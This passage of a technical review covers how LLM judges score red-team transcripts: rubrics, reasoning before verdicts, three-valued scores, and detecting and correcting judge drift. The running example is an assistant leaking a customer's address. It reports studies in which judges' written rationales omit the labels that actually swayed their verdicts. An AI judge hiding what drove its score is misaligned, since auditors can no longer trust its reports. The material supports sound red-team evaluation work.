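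Only the judges that answered directly had rubrics, so the study can't show whether reasoning adds anything once a judge has a good rubric. A red-team evaluator would want to use both.

The 4B judge's verdicts were also more consistent when it reasoned. The researchers swapped the order of the responses or added irrelevant information, such as a claim that most people preferred one of them, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. With reasoning, the average share of unchanged verdicts over six such changes rose from about 85% to 91%. On safety pairs, it rose from 92% to 94% over the five changes tested.

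### Removing the explanation

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 13 judges to explain before giving a verdict, then repeated the experiment with a prompt that allowed only the verdict. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and a pair counts as inconsistent if swapping the answers doesn't reverse the verdict. In the hard version, one model wrote all six answers, so they differ only slightly.

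These are the shares of inconsistent pairs in the hard version for six of the judges:

| Judge | All questions, with → without explanation | Safety questions, with → without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% → 24.4% | 26.8% → 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% → 34.9% | 40.3% → 30.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% → 41.7% | 35.3% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% → 38.6% | 34.6% → 39.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% → 64.9% | 37.9% → 78.5% |
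| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 62.5% | 58.1% → 78.9% |

A judge's general ability only partly predicts whether it needs to explain its reasoning before scoring. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation, while some of the strongest do as well or better without it. The largest losses from removing explanations were in weaker models, but GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent judges, improved. Qwen3-4B barely changed, while the larger Qwen3-30B became much worse. An evaluator therefore has to test each judge with and without explanations.

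On the safety questions, removing the explanation made nine of the 13 judges less consistent on hard pairs and ten less consistent on easy ones. This is mild evidence for keeping the explanation in safety work. The judges may still have done some reasoning without the explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is trained to reason before it answers and the prompt banned only the visible rationale.

SAGE measures consistency rather than accuracy. Across the 13 judges, less consistent models also made more errors against known answers (rank correlation 0.89). This supports using SAGE to choose between models, but it doesn't prove that a judge becomes more accurate whenever a new prompt makes it more consistent.

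In another experiment, each judge wrote a rubric once per question and then applied it to every pair of answers, which cut inconsistency by 16.1%. A judge that reasons from scratch each time can apply different standards to different answers, and a fixed list of criteria limits this.

### Reasoning narrows the spread of scores

Before an LLM judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and an evaluator with access to those probabilities can use them instead of just the written score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that step-by-step reasoning concentrates the probability on fewer scores. When GPT-4o scored single responses from RewardBench, the standard deviation of this distribution, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

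Suppose a judge scores a response 0, 1 or 2 for no leak, a partial leak or a full one:

| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.85 |
| With reasoning | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.12 |

The most likely score is 0 in both rows, but the mean with reasoning is a seventh of the mean without it. This is an improvement if the judge looked for the address and confirmed that it was missing, but it makes the score less accurate if the response is borderline. If people would give 40 of 100 such responses a 0, 35 a 1 and 25 a 2, the row without reasoning is right and the row with reasoning is badly overconfident.

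Some of the lost spread lies between different runs of the judge. By the law of total variance,

Var(s | x) = average over r of Var(s | x, r) + variance over r of the mean score given r

A single run shows only the spread in scores that remains after one particular piece of reasoning. If six runs in ten put almost all the probability on a score of 0 and the other four put it on 2, each run looks confident even though the runs disagree. Wang and colleagues generated one piece of reasoning per judgment, always taking the most likely next token, so their results leave out the spread between runs. An evaluator can capture it by running the judge several times with some randomness and averaging the scores, which takes several times the compute.

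In the main experiment, each judge scored two responses separately on a scale from 1 to 9. The judge was right if it gave the better response the higher score, and a tie counted as half right.

| Judge | Most likely score, with → without reasoning | Mean score, with → without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% → 84.0% | 87.4% → 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% → 72.2% | 72.7% → 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% → 62.7% | 63.8% → 72.1% |
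| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% → 66.0% | 64.6% → 75.2% |

Removing the reasoning helped the small judges considerably when the researchers used the mean, but only a little when they used the most likely score. It made little difference for GPT-4o. On the safety pairs, removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of the mean from 73.0% to 80.8% for Llama and from 65.7% to 76.6% for Prometheus, but barely changed it for GPT-4o and Mistral.

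Reasoning before the score does less harm in most red-team work than these figures suggest. Two responses often share the same most likely score, and using the mean breaks such ties. This helps when picking the better of two responses, but not when checking whether one response contains an address. Reasoning also helped most of the judges when they were given both responses at once and picked the better one. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% when it did this without reasoning.

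### When to use the mean

The mean has the smallest expected squared error, so it suits averages over many responses and comparisons between attacks. For decisions about a single response, such as whether to log it as a leak, the most likely score is more suitable because it is the least likely to be the wrong label. Suppose 100 similar responses have the probabilities in the first row of the example. Counting them by their most likely scores would give no full leaks, but there would be about 25 if those probabilities are calibrated in the strict sense.

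Evaluators shouldn't round a mean to get a label. A judge that gives 0 and 2 a probability of one half each has a mean of 1, the score for a partial leak, even though it gives that score no probability. The mean also depends on the accuracy of the probabilities, which someone has to check against human labels. As the example shows, an evaluator who turns reasoning on halfway through a project and reports mean scores can cause calibration drift without changing the rubric.

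### Tests on safety data

Narrow score distributions cause the most trouble when the false positive rate must be very low, as when an attack makes many attempts at each objective. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning's Razor* on nine safety datasets, four of user prompts and five of model responses, including responses from HarmBench. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to label text as safe or unsafe, either directly or after reasoning, and used the probability it assigned to "unsafe" as the score.

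Reasoning improved overall accuracy. At the default cut-off, the model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe items but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With the cut-off raised to keep the false positive rate at or below 1%, it caught 13.8% of unsafe items, compared with 40.0% without reasoning.

For 1,000 attempts with 100 real successes, those averages would give these results:

| | Real successes flagged | Failures flagged | Reported success rate |
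|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, default cut-off | 77 | 138 | 21.5% |
| Reasoning, 1% false positives | 14 | 9 | 2.3% |
| Direct, 1% false positives | 40 | 9 | 4.9% |

The cause was overconfidence. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and many of the errors were as extreme as the correct verdicts, so no cut-off could separate them. Without reasoning, errors more often had middling scores. On the HarmBench responses, the reasoning version had a true positive rate of almost zero at a false positive rate of 1% or even 5%.

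In one example, the model's probability that a harmless text was unsafe climbed from 9% to 99% as its reasoning went on. Chegini and colleagues also show that this probability rises on average across all the false positives. That average is weaker evidence than it seems, because they selected items the model had wrongly labelled "unsafe", so the probability had to end high. The comparison between the two versions doesn't have this selection problem.

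Labelling errors in the datasets may account for some of the loss. If 2% of the items labelled safe are actually unsafe, a judge that flags them with near certainty will appear to exceed the 1% limit, and raising the cut-off enough to exclude them also discards most of the correct verdicts. The model was also judging safety in general, without a rubric for a specific objective.

Combining the scores from the two versions recovered much of both advantages, but it requires access to the judge's probabilities. Asking the judge to state its confidence in words was a poor substitute, and on several datasets it caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate. Evaluators who see only the final verdict cannot adjust the cut-off, so only the error rates at the default setting matter to them.

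None of these experiments tests the effect of the schema alone on red-team transcripts. GuidedEval's judge writes a reason before each yes or no, and Li, Huang and colleagues' bespoke rubrics require evidence before a verdict, but neither study tested the same rubric without that requirement. A direct test would give one judge the same rubric and transcripts twice, once with the evidence fields and once with only the verdicts, and compare its error rates across attacks.

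### Reasoning written by the target

The target model may produce reasoning too, so evaluators must decide whether to show it to the judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models answer factual and mathematical questions, then asked ten judges whether each answer was correct, with and without showing them the answering model's reasoning. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% correctly.

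| Judge | Answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Verdicts correct, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 58.2% → 33.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.4% → 79.0% | 54.0% → 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 63.4% → 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 75.8% → 84.0% |

Fluent reasoning persuaded the weaker judges to accept wrong answers. The best judges found errors in it and became more accurate, though they also rejected more correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly rejected 2.2% of all answers when it couldn't see the reasoning and 10.2% when it could. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its reasoning made every judge more likely to accept them, including the strong ones.

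The judges also reacted to how smoothly the reasoning read. In another sample, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning and left the answers unchanged. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. All the judges in the study gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so it is unknown whether doing so would have reduced this effect.

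In a red-team evaluation, the target might write "I must protect this customer's privacy" in its reasoning, then give the customer's address to a stranger. A judge that reads both the reasoning and the response may credit the intention. The opposite case, where the reasoning contains the address but the response refuses to give it, is harder to score. Whether this is a leak depends on whether the stranger can see the reasoning, which the rubric should specify in advance. It is probably safest to have the judge score the response without seeing the reasoning, then score the reasoning separately if it matters.

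LLM judges seem able to score reasoning directly. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two LLM judges with three people on 80 safety samples, a mix of reasoning and final responses. Kappa between judges and people on whether the text was unsafe was 0.708 for reasoning and 0.741 for responses, a difference too small to mean much in a sample this small.

### What a written rationale is worth in an audit

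An auditor reads a judge's rationale to learn what determined the score, but the rationale often leaves this out. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of answers and stories with made-up labels saying, for example, when each was written or how educated its author was. They swapped the labels, measured how much the judges' choices shifted, and counted how many rationales mentioned the label.

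| Judge, label and material | Shift in choices | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, date, factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, date, stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, education, stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, date, factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, ethnicity, factual answers | −3 points | 46% |

A label could decide many of the verdicts without any of the rationales mentioning it. In the last row, by contrast, nearly half the rationales mentioned a label that made almost no difference to the verdicts. So whether a rationale mentions a factor is poor evidence of whether that factor mattered. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study of authorship and date labels, also found that rationales rarely mentioned the labels.

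Marioriyad and colleagues' prompt asked for the chosen response first and the reason second, so these rationales couldn't have influenced the verdicts. Reasoning written before the score might reveal more, because the score can depend on it. But a judge that favours confident writing could still quote the right passage and call it "precise" without mentioning that the tone raised its score.

A rationale can be useful in an audit even if it doesn't reveal the cause of the score, because it contains claims that can be checked. If the judge writes that the response gives the customer's house number and quotes "14 Mill Lane", the auditor can confirm that the response contains those words, compare them with the record and see that the claim is false. The auditor can also check whether the verdict follows from the findings, which would have caught the case where Claude Haiku described a failure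 correctly and then marked the criterion as met. When the verdict is "absent", there is no quotation to check, so somebody has to read a sample of those responses in full.

To find out what determined a score, an auditor has to change the response and run the judge again. Deleting the words that the judge quoted as evidence of a leak should change the verdict from "present" to "absent", unless the same information appears elsewhere in the response. Rewriting the rest in a colder or more hesitant tone should not change the verdict. If the verdict stays the same after the deletion or changes with the tone, the quoted words didn't determine it, even if the rationale sounds convincing.

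## How the four constraints compare and combine

Most studies of LLM judges change one part of the judging task at a time. They can show that a rubric or written reasoning helps, but not which helps more, or whether using both works better than using one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied several parts at once. It tested ten reasoning models on three tasks: rating the sentiment of sentences, rating their toxicity, and deciding whether answers to difficult questions were correct.

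### Scale, prompt and model in two rating tasks

For each rating task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff created 120 judge designs by combining the ten models with four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three levels of prompt detail. The base prompt gave little more than the task and the scale. The long prompt added scoring instructions for points on the scale, general principles, a step-by-step procedure and examples. For each task, at least ten people rated each of about 500 sentences from 1 to 7. A design's bias is its average score, converted to the 1 to 7 scale, minus the average human score.

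Most designs came close to the human ratings, with an average absolute bias of 0.11 points. The table shows how much the toxicity bias moved when only one design choice changed, with the largest change in brackets.

| Choice that changed | All four scales | Without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.19 (0.93) | 0.07 (0.29) |
| Prompt detail | 0.15 (0.71) | 0.13 (0.44) |
| Model | 0.15 (0.53) | 0.15 (0.53) |

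Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the model the dominant source of variance, but for toxicity bias this holds only when the −3 to 3 scale is excluded. On that scale, the judges rated sentences as more toxic than they were, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than the middle of the range.

The long prompt reduced toxicity bias mainly on the centred scale. Across all four scales, the average bias fell from 0.21 with the base prompt to 0.12 with the long one, but across the other three it fell only from 0.14 to 0.11. These averages imply that bias on the centred scale fell from about 0.42 to 0.15. Detailed instructions therefore helped most where the numbers were misleading without them. A three-valued score could have the same weakness if the evaluator doesn't define 0.5.

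The two finer scales had a slightly lower error per sentence (0.44 points on average, against 0.51 for the scale from 1 to 7). Rounding could explain the difference, because the human score is an average, such as 4.3, which a judge limited to whole numbers can't match. Even a judge that reproduced every human average exactly would be off by about 0.25 points after rounding, so the lower error isn't good evidence that judges can use the extra levels. The study didn't test a three-valued scale.

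### Detailed prompts and leniency

For the correctness task, the ten models judged answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, and the judges also saw the correct ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the same three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, low and medium, which makes 60 designs. They define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false positives:

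leniency = false positives / (false positives + false negatives)

Each prompt level produced 12,000 verdicts. The last three columns below follow from the reported leniency and error counts.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | False positives | False negatives | Error in the share marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 | +2.1 points |
| Short, with examples | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 | +1.5 points |
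| Long | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 | +0.2 points |

The long prompt made judges less lenient largely by making them reject more correct answers. False negatives tripled, while false positives fell by only a quarter. The share of answers marked correct still became more accurate, because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. They wouldn't cancel on a well-defended target, where the judge has few real successes to miss and many failures to mistake for successes.

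Part of the change may come from a different standard. The long prompt required judges to check the reasoning behind an answer and to reject the answer for one critical error, even if the final result looked plausible, which is like adding a condition to the address rubric. Nine of the ten models became stricter, and some became noticeably less accurate. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 23 errors with the base prompt and 76 with the long one.

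Reasoning effort made no significant difference. Accuracy was 96.4% at low effort and 96.5% at medium, and leniency was 66.9% and 69.2%, respectively. But the models could reason at both levels and every design returned only a verdict, so the comparison doesn't cover a judge that can't reason or one that has to write down its evidence.

Changing the model had the largest effect. Leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which may have favoured answers from another Google model. Two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 4.1% of all answers and on 36.5% of the 47 most ambiguous ones, compared with 2.5% and 17.5% for two designs that differed only in prompt detail.

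The accuracy figures are probably too high. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, the researchers used the majority verdict as the label. All 60 designs agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, so every design counted as right on those by definition. The judges were also given the correct answer. A judge with the customer's record is in a similar position, but a judge of technical advice usually isn't. None of the three tasks used red-team transcripts.

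### When the judge already has criteria

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested reasoning with and without clear criteria. GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 5 on BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark with criteria written for each test item. They removed the criteria, the reference answer (an example that deserves a 5) or both. The table gives the correlation with human scores, using the average of five scores per response.

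| What the judge received | Score only | Reasoning, then score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Without a reference answer, criteria alone added 0.219 to the correlation and reasoning alone added 0.065, but the two together added only 0.216. The interaction is the effect of reasoning with criteria minus its effect without them:

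(0.638 − 0.641) − (0.487 − 0.422) = −0.068

A negative interaction means the two improvements overlap. A judge without criteria can use its reasoning to work out what a good response needs, which the criteria would already specify.

Results on a second benchmark, EvalBiasBench, complicate this. It mixes correct answers with biased ones, which arguably makes it closer to red-team material. When GPT-4o scored these answers with criteria but no reference answer, reasoning raised the agreement among its repeated scores from 0.647 to 0.869 (Krippendorff's alpha). Although the test measured consistency rather than accuracy, the result is a reason to keep the reasoning for responses that may look better than they are.

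Yamauchi and colleagues also found that describing only the scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five. It would be risky to conclude from this that a three-valued scale doesn't need a definition of 0.5. Correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, so it may hardly change if a judge becomes too generous with its middle scores, even though the success rate could change a lot.

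Asking for an explanation does not guarantee a better judge either. Han and Kim compared HealthBench's official grading prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, with five other versions of the rubric. The official prompt agreed least with physicians, with a macro F1 of 0.619, about 0.06 below that of the original guideline. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the explanation may not be the cause.

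### Two measures of reliability

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* borrows a method from educational testing. It assumes that each response has an underlying quality θ, which the judge's scores reveal imperfectly. For one version of a prompt, the probability that a response scores k or higher is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here α measures how sharply the scores respond to quality, and βₖ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of scoring at least k. The researchers fitted this model to scores from four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. They then calculated two measures.

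To measure prompt consistency, the researchers calculated how widely quality varied among responses with the same score under each of the four versions of the prompt, then divided the standard deviation of the four results by their mean. Lower values are better, and the researchers accepted values up to 0.10.

Marginal reliability is the share of variation in estimated quality that comes from differences between responses:

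ρ = variance of the quality estimates / (variance of the quality estimates + average uncertainty of an estimate)

They accepted values of 0.70 or more. Neither measure uses human labels.

When seven judges rated replies in conversations, more detailed instructions mostly improved prompt consistency. Adding reasoning had mixed results, although the researchers say it improved consistency further. It made consistency worse on all five criteria for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B. On naturalness, GPT-4o improved from 0.10 to 0.01 (lower is better), while GPT-4o-mini worsened from 0.21 to 0.47.

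The number of score levels mainly affected marginal reliability. Averaged over the three criteria with graded scales, it was about 0.80 with three levels and 0.93 with five or seven. Some of that rise is automatic, because a finer score gives the statistical model more information about each response, whether or not people would recognise the extra distinctions. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories, also found that judges agreed best when there were five levels. These results count against three as the natural choice, although neither study tested levels defined by specific facts.

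Only one condition combined detailed instructions, reasoning and a five-point scale. Compared with the five-point scale alone, it improved prompt consistency in 12 of 21 cases and worsened it in 9. This is weak evidence that the improvements add up.

### Scored reference examples

An evaluator can also show the judge a response that already has a score. For the address objective, this might be the reply about the parcel at 14 Mill Lane, which scored 0.5. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, compared such examples with two other cheap changes: adding a one-sentence criterion for each category of question, and averaging the scores from eight calls. GPT-5.4 scored four responses to each request from 1 to 10 and had to give the best one the highest score.

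| Prompt | One call | Average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With a criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |
| With a poor response as the scored example | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| With both | not reported | 82.6% |

The criterion still helped after averaging, but the example didn't. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the criterion raised the eight-call result from 79.2% to 81.5%, and adding the example brought it back to 79.2%. The margins of error are about two points, so the example may not have hurt, though it clearly didn't add to the gain.

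This is a poor test of whether examples reduce calibration drift. GPT-5.4 had scored the examples itself, so they could convey its own standard but not a human one. The task also depends only on which response scores highest. If an example made a generous judge lower every score by two points, the judge's calibration might improve a great deal, but it would still pick the same winner. A red-team evaluator would use an example that people had scored, and would check the judge's scores rather than just its choice of winner.

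### Overlaps, dependencies and conflicts

A narrow objective and a bespoke rubric partly overlap. A rubric that requires the street and the house number already narrows the objective "leak private information", and the definitions of 0, 0.5 and 1 are a small bespoke rubric. An evaluator who has written these definitions carefully may gain little from refining the objective's wording.

The constraints also depend on one another, mostly in one direction. A rubric needs a definite objective, and the middle score and evidence fields need the rubric's criteria. It therefore makes sense to write the objective first, then the rubric, and then the score levels and output fields.

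In *Value Probes* (2026), a red-teaming study, the rubrics and the score scale don't match. The behaviour-specific rubrics describe scores from 1 to 10, but the judge has to convert them to a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt suggests that a 5 should become about 50 and a 10 about 95, but leaves the judge to decide what separates a 62 from a 67.

Bespoke rubrics and three-point scales can work well together. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that AI agents act on, LLM judges scored each item of a task-specific rubric as 0, 1 or 2. They matched the scores of three psychologists on 91.8% of 1,080 items. Most often, when they disagreed, the judge gave a 2 and the psychologists gave a 1. In a red-team evaluation scored 0, 0.5 or 1, that error would count partial leaks as full ones, so the boundary between 0.5 and 1 needs as much care as the one between 0 and 0.5.

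One constraint can also undo another:

- A longer rubric can add conditions for success, as the long prompt seems to have done in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's correctness task. The judge then misses real successes.
- Three values can discard what a detailed rubric finds. If a rubric has six points, a response that matches two and one that matches four may both score 0.5.
- Reasoning tends to push a judge's probabilities towards 0 or 1, which makes it harder to choose a cut-off with very few false positives.
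- Required fields create more ways for the output to be unreadable. In *Value Probes*, an unreadable reply scores 0, so formatting errors on successful attacks lower the success rate.

### Red-team evaluations that come close

No published red-team evaluation seems to use all four constraints and check the combination against human labels, but two come close. Huang and colleagues' GuidedEval, which experts checked, lacks only the three-valued score; it reports the share of points matched instead. Li and colleagues also combined bespoke rubrics with evidence before the verdict and compared the results with human labels, but their judge's verdict was either safe or unsafe. Both studies validated a whole system, so they can't show how much each part contributed.

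Other evaluations have a middle grade but lack a comparable human check. Dingeto and Leeney, for example, compared their judge only with another model. *ACEA* (2026), a system in which attacking and defending models compete, also grades each round at three levels. It added the middle grade after the score of a thirty-round battle added up to only 27.

*ACEA* counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the declared objective, and reports other disclosures separately. Its middle grade is for these incidental disclosures, not for partial success. If the shop's assistant withheld the address but gave out the customer's phone number, the disclosure would be useful to record, but it shouldn't count as half a success.

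### An experiment that would separate the constraints

A direct test would give the same saved transcripts to the same judges and change one constraint at a time, in every sensible combination. Two options for each of four constraints would normally make 16 conditions. Four of them don't make sense here, because a bespoke rubric for a vague objective would have to narrow it. That leaves 12:

| Objective | Rubric | Score | Output | Conditions |
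|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | General | 0–10 or three values | Score only or evidence first | 4 |
| Narrow | General | 0–10 or three values | Score only or evidence first | 4 |
| Narrow | Bespoke | 0–10 or three values | Score only or evidence first | 4 |

The main result should be how much the judge's error rates vary between attacks and targets, because a judge can become more accurate overall and still drift. For false positives, the evaluator would calculate a rate f for each pairing of attack and target, using n failed attempts. Some variation would appear by chance, so

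drift² = variance of f across pairings − average of f(1 − f) / (n − 1)

With 200 failed attempts per pairing and a false positive rate of 10%, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The same calculation works for the true positive rate. The effect of the three-valued score would be the average drift with it minus the average drift with the ten-point scale. The subtraction used above for criteria and reasoning would also give the interactions.

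To keep the comparison fair, the general rubric should be about as long as the bespoke one. Otherwise, length might explain any difference. The evaluator should use other transcripts to choose the cut-off on the ten-point scale, and decide beforehand whether 0.5 counts as a success. The judge's hidden reasoning should stay at the same setting throughout. People would need to label every transcript twice, once for the vague objective and once for the narrow one.

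Each objective would also need several rubrics by different authors. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested whether flawed answers could exploit model-generated rubrics. For Claude Opus, the outcome in 27 of 45 hard tasks depended on which of several rubrics for the task was used. With only one rubric per objective, researchers could mistake one author's good or bad luck for the effect of bespoke rubrics.

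The experiment would be affordable. Four attacks on three targets, with 200 failures and 100 successes for each attack-target pair, would need 3,600 transcripts and 7,200 human labels, slightly more than were collected for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. With three versions of each bespoke rubric, five judges and two runs, the judges would make 720,000 calls. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for 129,770 calls. At that rate, the calls would cost about $1,300, or more if the transcripts are long. People's time would cost more than the calls, and it might be impossible to find 100 real successes against a well-defended target.

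Researchers have run larger searches over judge designs. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) covered 4,480 configurations for judges that compare two answers, and *JudgeArena* (2026) turned the result into a default setup that users can change one option at a time. Such a search looks for the best overall configuration, which may perform well because of one component even though another makes it worse.

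As with checks on a rubric edit, the experiment should include at least one attack whose transcripts the rubric authors never saw.

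## Detecting and correcting the drift that remains

Prompt design controls only the judge's instructions. The shop can leave its address rubric unchanged and still get different scores if the provider replaces the model or a new attack produces responses that the judge is more likely to score incorrectly.

Providers don't always announce changes to their models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months by requesting a single token and tracking its probabilities. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the models. Two providers asked about suspected changes said they couldn't share details. A shift in these probabilities needn't alter a judge's verdicts, but it is an inexpensive warning that something has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that such changes weaken the link between a published evaluation and the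 system people actually use. A change in the judge also makes this year's success rate less comparable with last year's.

### Fixing the judge

Evaluators should first rule out the changes they can control. They can request a dated version of the judge instead of a name that points to the newest release, and store the prompt, settings and parser with the results. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared three commercial judges on mental-health conversations. They verified the prompt with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text, so differences between the judges' scores couldn't come from changes to its wording.

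An open-weight judge running on the evaluator's own computers can't change without the evaluator's knowledge, which is one reason Keeman and Keeman trained one. However, the ready-made open-weight judges they tried graded less accurately than the commercial ones.

Providers eventually retire hosted model versions, so evaluators should also save every transcript. A new judge can then rescore the old transcripts, so all the scores compared over time come from the same judge.

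### Rescoring an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed collection of human-labelled responses. The current judge rescores them before each evaluation and at intervals during a long one. Because the responses don't change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge, its prompt or the software around it.

The set has to be large enough to show the drift that matters. If the false positive rate (FPR) rises from 5% to 15%, a set with 50 failed attacks will show about five more false positives, which could be chance, while a set with 200 will show about 20 more. The set should also include difficult cases, such as the reply that gives the neighbour's address, because almost any judge will score a flat refusal correctly. But error rates will be higher on difficult cases than on ordinary responses, so the evaluator needs a separate random sample to estimate the judge's usual error rates.

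Frequent checks raise the risk of false alarms. Li tested the common practice of comparing recent anchor scores with the baseline after every new score and raising an alarm at the 5% significance level. This produced a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each check added another chance of a false alarm.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Li's alternative, in *Who Drifted*, is a running bet that the judge has changed. After every fifth new response, the judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. Let g be the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let g₀ be the average of g at the start. A bet that the judge has become stricter begins with a stake of 1 and multiplies it each time by

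e = 1 + λ(g₀ − g)

The method chooses λ, the size of the bet, from earlier results only. If the judge hasn't changed, e averages 1, so the stake isn't expected to grow. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however often somebody checks. A second bet, with the sign reversed, tests for leniency. With two bets on each of R scoring criteria, the alarm threshold is 2R/α. For five criteria and α = 0.1, the alarm sounds when any stake has grown a hundredfold.

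A separate monitor detects falling scores on new responses. The method attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off before the new-response alarm or within W responses after it. It attributes the change to the system if the anchor alarm goes off later than that or not at all.

If only the system has changed, the method wrongly attributes the change to the judge at most 10% of the time. If nothing has changed, it raises any alarm at most 20% of the time. It has no such limit on wrongly attributing a change in the judge to the system, although the paper's conclusion says the guarantee covers this error. How often this error happens depends on which alarm is raised first, and therefore on the number of anchors and how often the judge rescores them.

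Li tested two real changes to the judge on ratings of assistant responses (HelpSteer2) and summaries (TL;DR): a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a stricter prompt. The table shows the number of runs in which the drift was correctly attributed to the judge.

| Change to the judge | Anchors | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 50, one rescored per 20 responses | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
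| New version | 200, one rescored per 5 responses | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 50 | 200, one rescored per 5 responses | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 300 | 200, one rescored per 5 responses | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The abstract gives the last result as 240 of 240, but the detailed results cover 120 runs. In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the system had also got worse. Li counts "judge" as the right answer in those runs because the other alarm can't be trusted once the judge has changed. The shop would then have to recalibrate the judge before it could tell whether the assistant had also got worse.

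Detecting the new version took around 500 responses, or about 100 rescored anchors. An evaluator who runs red-team tests in batches can rescore the whole set at once and detect a change sooner. Li's system monitor would also need adapting, because it detects falling quality and the evaluator would need to detect a rising success rate.

Li pools the anchors across topics, so a change in the judge on only one topic could go unnoticed. Anchors also can't show that an unchanged judge misreads a new attack, because they contain no responses to it. To detect such errors, people have to label a fresh random sample of responses from each new attack and target without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include responses that the judge scored 0, or the evaluator won't find out what the judge missed.

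### Correcting the reported rate

With error rates from such a sample, the evaluator can correct the success rate. The earlier formula for the observed rate is equivalent to

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

where TPR is the true positive rate and p is the true success rate. Solving for p gives

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the earlier address example, the observed rate was 0.225 after the FPR had risen to 0.15, and the TPR was 0.90. The correction gives 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.10, which is the true rate. If the shop still uses the old FPR of 0.05, it gets 0.175 / 0.85 = 0.206, which is about twice the true rate and hardly better than no correction. The correction therefore becomes inaccurate if the judge's error rates change and the shop doesn't update them.

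Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays accurate under one kind of distribution shift, where the attack success rate changes but the judge's error rates don't. An attack that produces stories or half-answers can change those error rates. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating separate error rates for different kinds of response, such as short and long ones. In red teaming, the natural way to group responses is by attack and target.

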